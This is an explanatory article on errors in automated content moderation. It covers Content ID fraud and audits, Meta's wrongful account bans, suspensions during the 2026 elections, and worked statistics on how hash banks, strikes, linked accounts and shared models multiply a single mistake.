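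About 800 artists came forward afterwards, and the court ordered the men to pay $3,365,352.85 in restitution, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. That is about 14 percent of what the scheme took in. The men also forfeited cash, cars and property. Many other artists presumably never learned they were owed anything.

The dispute process was poorly suited to catching this fraud. A fan who had uploaded someone else's song had no right to it either, so had no grounds to dispute the claim. The artist had grounds, but the claim was on the fan's video. A fraud like this can run for years with little effect on dispute statistics.

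Other people make false claims to get videos taken down. Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026) describes attackers who set up websites, backdate them and use them to claim ownership of journalists' work. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the lab, says this is "almost trivial" to do because review systems accept superficial evidence and the victims then have to disprove it.

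Restricting access to the matching system seems to keep out some people who make false claims. YouTube judged that more than 6 percent of the removal requests sent through its public web form in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership, and it reported that the rate of attempted abuse there was over ten times that of its other copyright tools. But these figures include only the abuse that YouTube noticed, and MediaMuv's claims looked legitimate for years.

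### Why so few people dispute

The numbers for 2025, as TorrentFreak reported them from YouTube's own data, look very good for Content ID at first.

| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 67.42% (about 8.7 million) |
| Claims that reached the last stage before court | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

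YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a sign that the system is accurate, which is a reasonable starting point. Most people who put a hit song in a holiday video know they don't own it and aren't surprised by the claim. If half of all claims were wrong, more than one uploader in 200 would probably object.

Critics look at the outcomes of disputes. In Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, Paul Keller read the first figures, for early 2021, as proof of excessive blocking. Uploaders won 60 percent of disputes in that period, and their success rate has been higher since. In 2025 they won about 8.7 million disputes, which is a lot of apparently bad claims, though only 0.35 percent of the total.

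An uploader can win a dispute even if the claim was correct. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the second half of 2023, says uploaders won disputes either because the claimant released the claim or because it didn't respond in time. Google gives one combined figure for the two. The average active rights holder faced about 2,900 disputes in 2025, and the largest must have faced far more. A label may own the song in a video with 40 views but let its claim expire because the dispute isn't worth its time.

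The appeals are somewhat stronger evidence. Uploaders who appealed after a claimant had rejected their dispute won 75 percent of the time. These claimants had already insisted on their claim once, but most lost or gave up when the next step required a formal legal request. Some probably decided that a valid claim wasn't worth the trouble, but it's hard to believe that this explains three-quarters of the cases.

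#### Fear, cost and indifference

The critics also argue that the dispute rate is low because people are afraid. EFF interviewed three long-time video creators and concluded that Content ID works partly through fear of the law and of large media companies. The creators also felt they had to be on YouTube and so couldn't leave in protest. Three people are a small sample, and EFF has campaigned against filters for years.

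Most of the EU creators interviewed for *We Learn Through Mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) also censored themselves, avoided certain material or altered their work before posting it, because they expected punishment and felt unable to use the appeals process. Dispute rates can't include this harm, because a parody that nobody uploads produces no claim to dispute.

Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, studied 135 videos in which YouTubers complained about copyright enforcement, often because claims ignored fair use. People who make such videos are angrier than average and usually have an audience, so they can't represent the many uploaders who did nothing about the claims against them.

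An uploader who can't estimate the risk of a strike may sensibly leave a wrong claim undisputed. Suppose winning a dispute is worth $20 to the uploader, the chance of winning is 67 percent, and a strike would do $2,000 of damage to the channel (the dollar amounts are invented). The expected gain is $13.40, so disputing loses money on average if the risk of a strike is above 0.67 percent. YouTube's instructions warn that abusing the dispute process can bring penalties, and they suggest legal advice for anyone who is unsure.

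Uploaders probably leave claims undisputed more out of indifference than fear. Most claims only put ads on a video, and an uploader who wasn't earning anything from it loses nothing by ignoring them. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9 percent of removals made through the web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims, even though contesting a removal involves a formal legal notice. The form attracts more false claims, which must explain part of the difference, but uploaders also evidently accept the paperwork when their video has been taken down.

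Uncontested claims, like removals that nobody appeals, may be right or wrong. An error rate of 1 percent among the 2.49 billion uncontested claims would mean about 25 million wrongful claims, nearly three times the number that uploaders overturned.

### Testing Content ID with known music

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, tested Content ID by uploading music whose legal status they already knew. According to Tushnet's notes on Bechtold's talk, they posted more than 10,000 private videos and recorded how it responded. The material included 793 recordings and 790 compositions by 49 composers.

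One test used classical works that were clearly out of copyright, in recordings that the performers had released under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work. Content ID flagged 45 percent of the recordings, although none should have drawn a claim.

Another test used 4,000 protected tracks from Spotify, by popular and obscure artists on large and small labels. Content ID claimed 54.6 percent of them, and four companies accounted for more than half of the claims. Major labels' tracks were claimed more often than smaller labels' tracks, by either 37.5 percent or 37.5 percentage points; the notes don't make clear which.

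In their abstract, the researchers attribute the problems mainly to YouTube's rules about who gets access to the matching technology, rather than to the technology itself, which they call "advanced" without giving an accuracy rate. They say "copyright trolls" are responsible for the claims on public-domain music. LatinAutorPerf, a Latin American music rights group, made three times as many claims as Universal, the next most frequent claimant. One audience member objected to the word "troll", saying that trolls over-enforce rights they really have, and called these claimants fraudsters. But the number of claims can't show intent, because an organisation with a huge catalogue and poor records of old works could produce the same pattern through carelessness.

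#### Why 45 percent is not the error rate

The 45 percent figure is the share of unprotected works that drew a claim, not the share of all claims that are wrong. The two differ because most music on YouTube is protected. The table applies the audit's rounded rates to 100,000 hypothetical uploads, 1,000 of which contain only public-domain music in freely licensed recordings.

| | Protected music | Unprotected music | Total |
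|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 54,450 | 450 | 54,900 |
| Not claimed | 44,550 | 550 | 45,100 |
| Total | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 54,900 claims, 450 are wrong, or 0.8 percent. YouTube could therefore be right that the great majority of its claims are valid, even if someone who uploads old classical music has a nearly 50 percent chance of a wrongful claim on each upload.

The true figure could be well above 0.8 percent. The audit concentrated on expired copyrights and compositions, so it did not measure mistaken claims against critics, parodists or people with licences. It also covered only music. Because the videos were private, it probably missed claims that rights holders make by hand after finding a video. These were only 0.31 percent of cases in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

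The figure for missing claims is harder to interpret, because an unclaimed track isn't necessarily a failure. Some owners are happy to let fans use their music. Tushnet also suggested that some of the small labels might not be real. Spotify fills playlists with music that it owns, and it may not care whether the same tracks turn up on YouTube.

#### Would wider access help?

Small labels that don't qualify for Content ID can send removal requests by hand or pay a distributor to make claims for them, which usually costs 20 to 30 percent of the revenue. Giving these labels direct access would probably leave fewer protected tracks unclaimed, but it is much less clear that it would reduce false claims. MediaMuv gained access through one of these intermediaries, and the web form, which is open to everyone, has the worst record of abuse.

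Checking ownership before a reference file starts producing claims would be a more promising way to prevent wrongful ones, particularly for compositions by people who died centuries ago. YouTube can already disable faulty references, require manual review for whole categories and expel partners who misuse the system. Requiring review for claims on Bach would affect few legitimate rights holders. When another participant asked whether YouTube could do more, Bechtold answered that further improvements might cost too much. He said that the large rights holders have used the system for almost two decades, and that they and YouTube may have settled on the present level of error.

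## What happens to people whose accounts are closed by mistake?

People whose accounts are closed by mistake lose all their posts, messages and contacts at once, and often their other accounts with the same company. By comparison, a wrongful copyright claim usually leaves the video up and costs the uploader some ad money. Since the spring of 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users have said that Meta closed their accounts for no good reason, often while accusing them of sexually exploiting children.

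### The bans at Meta

The cases reported in the press date back to April 2025, and complaints multiplied from May. By early July, more than 100 people had told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, according to a BBC report reposted by RTC 89FM. In August, BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* put the number above 500.

A petition accusing Meta of closing accounts without human support grew over the same period. Arise News reported more than 27,000 signatures in July 2025, and WKMG's *Instagram blocks News 6 meteorologist from posting hurricane updates* (2025) reported more than 40,000 in early September. By July 2026 there were over 60,000, according to The Next Web. These reports seem to describe the same petition. If they do, it gained about 13,000 signatures in two months and about 20,000 in the next ten. The slowdown would fit a wave of closures that peaked in summer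 2025, but petitions tend to slow down anyway, and people can sign without having lost an account.

Nobody outside Meta knows what caused the bans. The Daily Wire links them to new AI moderation models that Meta reportedly introduced around May 2025. In July, Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. It also amended its child exploitation policy three times, starting on July 17. The amendments came too late to explain bans in May and June, but the removals may have started earlier.

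There is some direct evidence that software acted alone. Meta disabled the Facebook accounts of Amira Irfan, a business lawyer in Florida, on July 12, 2025. She told WKMG that the company's message said its technology had found the violation and then taken action. Most users received only the name of a rule. Knowles (2026) reports in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* that a Meta spokesperson didn't answer when a Chicago television station asked whether the company used AI to look for violations.

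#### What Meta says

Meta has never accepted that the problem was widespread. In June 2025 it acknowledged banning some Facebook Groups by mistake but denied any wider fault on Facebook or Instagram. In August it said it had seen no significant increase in incorrect enforcement, according to WRTV's *Columbus teacher wrongfully accused by Meta of child exploitation*. It added that no system is perfect, that people can appeal, and that it restores anything it finds was removed by mistake. Its published figures showed fewer actions over child sexual exploitation than at the peaks in 2023 and 2024.

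In July 2026, Meta blamed its older tools for all five account bans raised in The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (2026). In the reply as The Next Web reported it, Meta didn't argue that any of the bans had been correct.

Meta's denial and the users' complaints could both be true. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of those 635,000 removals were mistakes, that would be 6,350 innocent people, more than twelve times the number who contacted the BBC. If 1 percent was also the usual error rate, Meta could truthfully say that its enforcement had not become less accurate.

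### Three cases

A former teacher from London, whom BBC News calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May 2025 over an accusation of child sexual exploitation. He spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and concluded that he had broken the rule. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and emailed him an apology, saying he had done nothing wrong. A few hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got Facebook back two days later but was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published its story.

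A person apparently checked his case and agreed with a finding that Meta later withdrew, so it doesn't fit well with the usual description of automated decisions that no person ever checks.

In Columbus, Indiana, a teacher who is married to a pastor received the same accusation on June 10, 2025, while she was at church. She had just sent a 16-year-old member of the congregation a link about an online course, but could not tell whether that had triggered the ban. She also lost access to Facebook, because her account there was linked to her Instagram account. She appealed that day and was still waiting nine weeks later, on August 12. WRTV then sent her details to Meta, which restored both accounts within hours and said it had removed them incorrectly.

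Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. One night in March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. The company never said which post was at fault, according to Notebookcheck. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she couldn't ask for another review. Her husband compared it to somebody shutting their shop overnight.

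### How many of the bans were mistakes?

The strongest evidence of error is Meta restoring an account and apologising. The table gives seven more cases from 2025 and early 2026. In five, the accusation was child sexual exploitation. Boussihmed was accused of breaking the rules on account integrity, and Edmonstone of breaking those on cybersecurity.

| Account holder | Time locked out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
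| David, Aberdeen | 4 weeks | Meta rejected his appeal, then restored his account within hours of a press inquiry and apologised |
| "Lucia", Texas | Just over 2 weeks | Meta restored her account about seven hours after a press inquiry, without explanation |
| Yassmine Boussihmed, Eindhoven | About 4 months | Meta restored her accounts after a press inquiry, then suspended her personal one five minutes later |
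| Duncan Edmonstone, Cheshire | 12 days | Meta reinstated him |
| Natalie Martinez, Illinois | 3 days the first time | She won an ordinary appeal, lost the accounts again and won again |
| Michael Calabro, Chicago | About 3 months | Meta restored his accounts some two months after a reporter began asking |
| Talon Doak, Calgary | Over 4 months | He was still waiting for an answer when his story appeared |

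People also recover accounts without a journalist's help, but press coverage leaves most of them out because someone whose appeal succeeds in three days rarely calls a television station. Even among the people Knowles interviewed, Martinez recovered her accounts through the ordinary process, and so did a man who had waited three months.

News reports may also include people whom Meta banned correctly but who insist that they are innocent. A reporter usually can't check, because Meta doesn't disclose the offending post. Doak's case therefore rests largely on his own account of what he posted. Restoring an account is better evidence of a mistake, though an unexplained restoration like Lucia's could reflect a wish to end the bad publicity.

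Lists compiled by campaigners also need checking. The Advocate reported that when a group called Repro Uncensored published the names of accounts it said Meta had targeted, Meta replied that most were active again and that three had never existed. Meta's spokesperson also acknowledged that the company had suspended some of the accounts in error.

These cases show that Meta has wrongly banned people, that some bans lasted for months, and that ordinary appeals sometimes failed where a press inquiry succeeded. They don't show what share of bans are wrongful, or even roughly how many are.

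#### Hacked accounts

Software may sometimes correctly flag material that someone other than the account's owner posted. Athenia Rodney, whose group has organised Juneteenth celebrations in New York for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to the company's employees on LinkedIn. According to The Next Web, nothing worked until the Times intervened.

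Kayleigh May, a shop owner in Indiana, told WRTV that somebody had added an email address to her account and later posted inappropriate content on her business page while she slept. Meta told her in a support chat that it was her fault. In Brazil, the journalist Emília Bizzotto has twice lost her Instagram account since a hacker allegedly used it to distribute illegal material, LatAm Journalism Review reported.

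Closing a hijacked account quickly is right because it stops the thief and protects everyone who might see the material. But it is a mistake to treat the owner as the offender and keep the account closed. No classifier can prevent this mistake, however accurate it is, because the picture doesn't show who was logged in. Meta's newer systems, which also check logins and password changes, could help if the company uses them to decide whom to blame.

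### What people lose

Some people lose money when their accounts are closed by mistake, though few can say how much. Doak, a DJ and music producer, found work through an account with 10,000 followers and more than a million impressions a month. He lost it in April 2025, just before his busiest season. He told CTV News that he had missed playing the Calgary Stampede and couldn't show anyone the big stages he did play that summer. Irfan says Meta charged her close to $1,500 for ads while her business's page was disabled, and that a formal demand letter recovered only her personal account.

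Some people lose income because of an accusation against someone else. Natalia, a nurse in a children's intensive care unit in California, received a notice on July 2, 2025, accusing her of child exploitation. Her email address was linked to the Instagram page of her boyfriend's building firm, so that page disappeared too. He told KABC that about five potential customers had contacted him that day (*Locked out of Instagram?*, 2025).

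Natalia also lost 15 years of photographs and other memories. TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* reports that Jasmine Ault lost 20 years of personal data and contacts when Meta permanently disabled her Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that she couldn't reach a human at the company. Richard Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, advises people to back up their data and never to trust it to one social media company. Backups can preserve photographs, but they can't restore 10,000 followers or a support group that meets only on Facebook.

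For some people, the most important thing they lost was a support group. Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, told BBC News that advice from his private Facebook groups, which he called his "lifeline", had made a difference to other patients' treatment. Calabro lost touch with a cancer support community, and Martinez with a group for her daughter's diabetes. Edmonstone's ban lasted only 12 days, so company statistics would count it as a quick correction.

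People who lose their Facebook or Instagram accounts can also lose WhatsApp, which Meta owns too. Marty Macias of Long Beach, who used WhatsApp to talk to her family in Mexico, lost all three. The Next Web points out that losing WhatsApp is especially serious in Europe, where many people use it to arrange work and childcare. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, whom Meta has banned three times, described losing WhatsApp without warning or explanation.

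#### The accusation

An accusation of child sexual exploitation does harm even if Meta gives the account back. It is particularly frightening for people who work with children or hold positions of trust. Lucia, a 21-year-old who wants to become a lawyer in juvenile justice, wondered whether Meta had closed her account because of a photograph of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Jesse Vetterl, a paramedic in Alberta, told CTV News that being "labelled with something so harsh" was worse than losing social media.

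Meta sends the accusation privately, so most of a user's friends see only that the account is gone. But the user can't refute the accusation without knowing what it is based on. Michael McConnell, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, called such closures "not only inexplicable: unexplained", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

According to AARP, Meta says it "can't restore accounts that were disabled for severe violations", which include this one. But it restored several of the accounts described above, presumably because it had first withdrawn its finding of a violation.

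### When the police become involved

Ryan feared that the police would knock on his door. The users in these Meta cases describe only the fear of an investigation, but an earlier case at Google led to an actual one. That case began in February 2021, and the journalist Kashmir Hill reported it in the New York Times in August 2022.

A father in San Francisco, whom Hill called Mark, noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and Mark's phone automatically copied them to his Google account. A classifier flagged them as child sexual abuse material. A human moderator would normally have checked them before Google reported them, so the decision was probably not fully automated.

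Google closed Mark's account two days after he took the pictures. He lost his email, photographs and contacts. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. The San Francisco police obtained his data and investigated. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but couldn't tell Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report that cleared him. Google still refused to reopen the account, and it stood by its decision when Hill asked.

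Google did not restore Mark's account after the police cleared him of the crime. The two may have reached different conclusions about the same photographs because the police considered the circumstances, while Google looked mainly at the images. Google might have applied its own rule correctly.

### Suspensions during the 2026 elections

In autumn 2026, Meta's systems restricted political campaigns in the United States and Brazil shortly before people voted. Most of the restrictions were brief, but an hour can matter a great deal to a campaign, and critics suspected Meta of interfering on purpose.

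#### No Kings

No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, held its fourth national day of action on October 17 to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. Wallace (2026) writes in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that Instagram suspended the coalition's account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the events. The page was offline for about 90 minutes. Organisers did not regain full access until 5:33 p.m., according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026).

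Meta called it an error the same day. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. On Sunday he said instead that a tool using Anthropic's AI model Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at roughly four times the normal rate, which looked like bot activity to Meta's security system. He didn't say who was running the tool or why. The coalition said the explanation didn't make sense, and that people had also reported trouble seeing posts about early voting.

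Meta said an automated review found the mistake about an hour later and restored the page. If so, software made the error and then corrected it faster than many human review teams would have.

#### The Florida Senate campaign

On the evening of October 27, a week before the election, Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", an outreach page for Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida. Her campaign was posting live from a rally in a county with a large Puerto Rican population. According to Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, the notice cited the rules on account integrity and gave her until April 25, 2027 to appeal, almost six months after the vote.

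*Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate's Instagram Page?* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Angie Nixon said her Latino outreach page was back an hour later. The 50501 Movement, a progressive protest group, said it had been down for well over an hour. Two days later, Meta had still not publicly explained the suspension, according to *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page* (McMorris, 2026). By November 3 the company had blamed its automated systems, Wallace reported.

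The 50501 Movement took the two suspensions as a sign that neither was a mistake. Ferguson notes that Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and $5 million to his White House ballroom. Those gifts are a fair reason for suspicion, but they aren't evidence about why a security filter acted. A simpler explanation for the timing is that protests and rallies produce sudden bursts of activity, which anti-bot systems are designed to detect. Such systems would tend to misfire when a campaign is busiest, whichever side it is on. Testing this would require a comparison with equally active conservative accounts, and Meta hasn't published one.

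#### Lula's campaign in Brazil

The dispute in Brazil was mostly about restrictions, not closed accounts. On October 10, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, partly by limiting the sharing of some of Lula's posts. Dias (2026) reports in *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election* that Meta had also blocked ads from the official campaign account of Lula's party before the first round.

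Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and called the problems "minor technical issues". The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo then reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. These messages are much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than supporters' complaints, but a technical fault can affect one side more without anyone intending it. Brazil's electoral prosecutors, however, argued that the difference between the candidates undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

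Ordinary users also complained to CTRL+Z, a nonprofit that Dias cofounded and directs, which collected more than 1,100 reports of blocked accounts, restricted features and sudden drops in reach. Some described activist posts that Meta had apparently mistaken for terrorism or child abuse material. More than 90 percent of the reports came from Lula's supporters, but this can't show bias, because people chose whether to respond and Lula's side was the one publicly complaining about Meta.

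After the court ordered equal treatment, Meta listed 17 measures it was taking. One was human review within two hours of an automatic restriction. According to Wallace, this covered only the presidential campaigns' ad accounts, not their ordinary accounts or those of other candidates and voters.

The same promise would have done little for No Kings or Nixon, even if it had covered them, because both pages were visible again in less than two hours. They needed a check before the suspension. Carbonaro reports that the Oversight Board said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. Large political accounts are few enough that a company could require a person's approval before software suspends one. Twitter promised this in 2020 for permanent suspensions of any account.

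## How does automation multiply a single error?

Human moderators also misread jokes and delete harmless pictures, but a single mistake by software can affect more posts and accounts. Software makes more decisions than people could, applies one decision to every copy of a picture, adds up strikes until it closes an account, and can extend a ban to a person's other accounts. A safeguard against one of these effects may do nothing about the others.

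### Volume

Facebook reported making 171.81 million moderation decisions in the EU between July and December 2025 on its own initiative to enforce its terms. It reported a precision of 0.96 for its automated moderation. If 4 percent of those decisions were wrong, Facebook wrongly penalised people about 6.9 million times in six months, or about 37,000 times a day.

This figure is rough because a precision of 0.96 could be rounded from anything between 0.955 and 0.965, which would mean 6.0 to 7.7 million mistakes. More importantly, the two numbers may not cover the same decisions. The total includes decisions by human reviewers, and most of it probably concerns accounts, since Trujillo and colleagues found that more than 75 percent of Meta's entries in the EU database concern accounts. If Facebook measured precision only on posts, and posts were a quarter of the total, the same arithmetic would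 give about 1.7 million wrongly removed posts, and the error rate for the other 129 million decisions would be unknown.

At the same error rate, a harmless post is as likely to be wrongly removed on a small platform as on a huge one. But a platform that makes millions of mistakes doesn't know which decisions were wrong, so it depends heavily on users to point them out.

### One mistake, many copies

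Suppose people post 10,000 copies of a lawful image, and a reviewer has a 2 percent chance of wrongly judging that it breaks the rules. If a different reviewer judges each copy independently, they will remove about 200. With fingerprint matching, someone judges the image once and the software applies that verdict to every copy, so there is a 2 percent chance that it removes all 10,000 and a 98 percent chance that it removes none.

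| | Independent reviewers | One database entry |
|---|---|---|
| Average number removed | 200 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 1,400 |
| Chance that every copy disappears | practically zero | 2% |

The standard deviation measures how far the result typically differs from the average. For n copies and an error rate p, it is √(np(1 − p)) with independent reviewers and n√(p(1 − p)) with a single entry. The second is √n times as large, and √n is 100 here.

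Each person who posts the image has a 2 percent risk either way, so the average number of mistakes doesn't show the difference. With independent reviewers, about 9,800 copies stay up, and someone who loses a copy can post it again with a 98 percent chance of success. A bad entry removes every copy from the platform and blocks every new attempt to post the image. This hardly matters for a holiday photo, but it amounts to censorship when the image is a protest cartoon.

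Real reviewers aren't fully independent, because they learn from the same guidance. If the correlation between any two verdicts is ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 14 to 141. Human moderation can therefore produce shared errors too, though on these numbers the standard deviation for a single entry is still ten times as large.

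A single threshold setting can spread a mistake across many posts. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed before removing content from Israel and Gaza. The change applied to four policies and all languages, and it affected every post that scored between the old threshold and the new one. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), the change reduced the risk of missing violations but also led to "drastic removal of non-violating content".

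#### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating someone on the ground, with a slogan Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Facebook deleted the post sixteen months later, although it had only three views and nobody had reported it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a matching bank for criminal organisations. Meta can set these banks to scan old posts as well as new uploads.

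Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind. If each reviewer independently made errors 2 percent of the time, both would be wrong only 0.04 percent of the time, and the average number of wrongful removals in the example above would fall from 200 to 4. The safeguard is much weaker if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If the second reviewer repeats the first's errors half the time, the chance of a bad entry falls only to 1 percent.

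Users appealed 215 of the cartoon's removals and won 210, or 98 percent. Reviewers had decided 210 times that the cartoon was harmless, yet it stayed in the bank. The user in the Board's case lost the appeal because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, on incitement to violence. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

The removals and successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time this user's post came down, but a month later Meta still hadn't reviewed the entry. Meta restored the remaining copies and canceled the resulting strikes and feature limits only after the Board took the case.

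The public still doesn't know how many copies Facebook deleted, and the 215 appeals give only a minimum. Meta spent a long time verifying the total, then barred the Board from publishing it, saying it wouldn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board called the number significant even at Meta's scale.

### Strikes that add up

One wrongful strike rarely closes an account, so the risk depends on how many an innocent person collects before the old ones expire. Suppose a platform closes accounts at five strikes, and someone posts 1,000 harmless items a year, each with the same small chance of a wrongful strike. If the mistakes are independent, the number of strikes roughly follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events. With an average of λ strikes a year, the chance of getting five or more is

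1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24).

| Wrongful strikes per harmless post | Average strikes a year (λ) | Innocent accounts closed within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 5% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 56% |

When the error rate rises fivefold, account closures rise about 150-fold. Frequent posters face nearly all of this risk. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, someone who posts 100 items a year instead of 1,000 has about a 0.02 percent chance of losing their account.

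The numbers are illustrative. Meta doesn't publish the number of strikes at which it closes an account, and the safeguards in its strike system would lower the risk. Meta said that mistakes affected less than one in 1,000 posts in late 2025. At that rate, a typical frequent poster would receive wrongful strikes on less than 0.1 percent of posts, the rate in the table's first row, even if every mistake brought a strike.

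But many more accounts can close even if the average error rate stays at 0.1 percent. Suppose a tenth of these frequent posters face an error rate of 0.5 percent, perhaps because they use slang that the classifier misreads, and the rest face about 0.06 percent. The average is still 0.1 percent, so a platform that tracks only its overall error rate would see no change. Yet about 5.6 percent of accounts now close within the year, 15 times as many as before, and nearly all of the closed accounts belong to that tenth.

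Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A person who posts several versions of a cartoon wrongly added to a bank of banned images could collect several strikes from one mistake. In a 2024 paper, the Oversight Board warns that automation can add violations so quickly that an account is disabled before the user has had much time to learn what the system penalizes. According to the Board's decision on account bans, Meta also considers an account's strike history when it reviews an account that users have reported, so a wrongful strike might make a reviewer more suspicious of the next harmless post.

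### From one account to the next

In the case behind that decision, Meta also closed other accounts linked to the man who had threatened a journalist. Two of those accounts had targeted her as well. Closing linked accounts makes sense when the ban is right, because otherwise the person can carry on from another account.

Closing all of a person's accounts when one is banned multiplies the harm of a wrongful ban. Suppose someone has three accounts, each with an independent 0.4 percent chance of being wrongly banned. The chance of losing all three is about one in 16 million if the accounts are treated separately, but about one in 84 if losing one means losing all. The average number of wrongly closed accounts also nearly triples, because each mistake closes all three.

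Opening a new account may not help. Some people who commented on the Board's case said that Meta had closed their new accounts for breaking the rule against returning after a ban. If the original ban was a mistake, the only rule the person broke was one that applied to them because of that mistake.

A mistake can also spread from one company to another. Meta and other companies share a database of hashes through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. If a harmless video entered a list like this, every company that deleted matches automatically would delete it. A company that reviewed matches before deleting them might catch the error. The error with the Colombian cartoon probably didn't spread this way. The digital rights group CDT (2022) thought the bank involved was likely Meta's own, though it couldn't tell whether Meta kept the shared hashes separate.

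The Board now wants social media companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. The journalist's case is a good argument for this, since she said the abuse had followed her across several platforms. But if companies acted on each other's findings without checking them, one false accusation could get someone's accounts removed on many platforms.

### Many services, one model

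Companies that use the same model can make the same mistakes without exchanging any information. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after farms that all plant one crop and can lose it to a single disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a group of decision-makers can do worse overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them alone. Its main examples are employers and lenders. The result doesn't apply directly to platforms, because they don't compete for a limited supply of harmless posts the way employers compete for good applicants.

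Exclusion is the more relevant worry. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarises Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even when overall accuracy is high. In later work, Creel argues that the excluded could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She favours having each firm add some randomness to its decisions. In moderation, that might be tolerable for borderline insults, but no platform should randomly let child abuse material through.

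Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They take the share of people whom every decision-maker fails and divide it by the share one would expect if the failures were unrelated:

H = (observed share failed by all) / (product of the individual failure rates).

Suppose three services have the same million users, and each wrongly bans 2 percent of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.02³ of the users, or 8 people, would lose all three accounts. If the services used one model and gave it the same information, 20,000 would. H, the ratio of the actual number to the number expected by chance, would then be 2,500. An H of 1 means that the overlap is no greater than chance.

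On three datasets common in fairness research, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. The method of adaptation mattered a lot. Training only a simple final layer on the shared model consistently produced more overlap in failures than fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself. Two platforms that rent the same language model might therefore make fairly different mistakes if they adapt it differently. But the experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are much older than the models Meta now uses, and they didn't test moderation.

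#### Does variety reduce the number of mistakes?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the main reply to the objection that shared algorithms exclude people. If 90 firms each hire a different one of 100 applicants, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the objection fails because sharing changes who is left out, but not how many.

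This reply is convincing for jobs but much weaker for moderation. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would find work when the firms used different algorithms. They set this case aside because it assumes extra jobs. But platforms do work this way, since leaving one person's account open doesn't require closing anyone else's.

Using different models still wouldn't reduce the total number of wrongful bans in the example. Three services that each have a 2 percent error rate wrongly close 60,000 accounts per million users, whether or not they share a model.

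| Per million people | Unrelated mistakes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly closed accounts | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| People who lose at least one account | 58,808 | 20,000 |
| People who lose all three | 8 | 20,000 |

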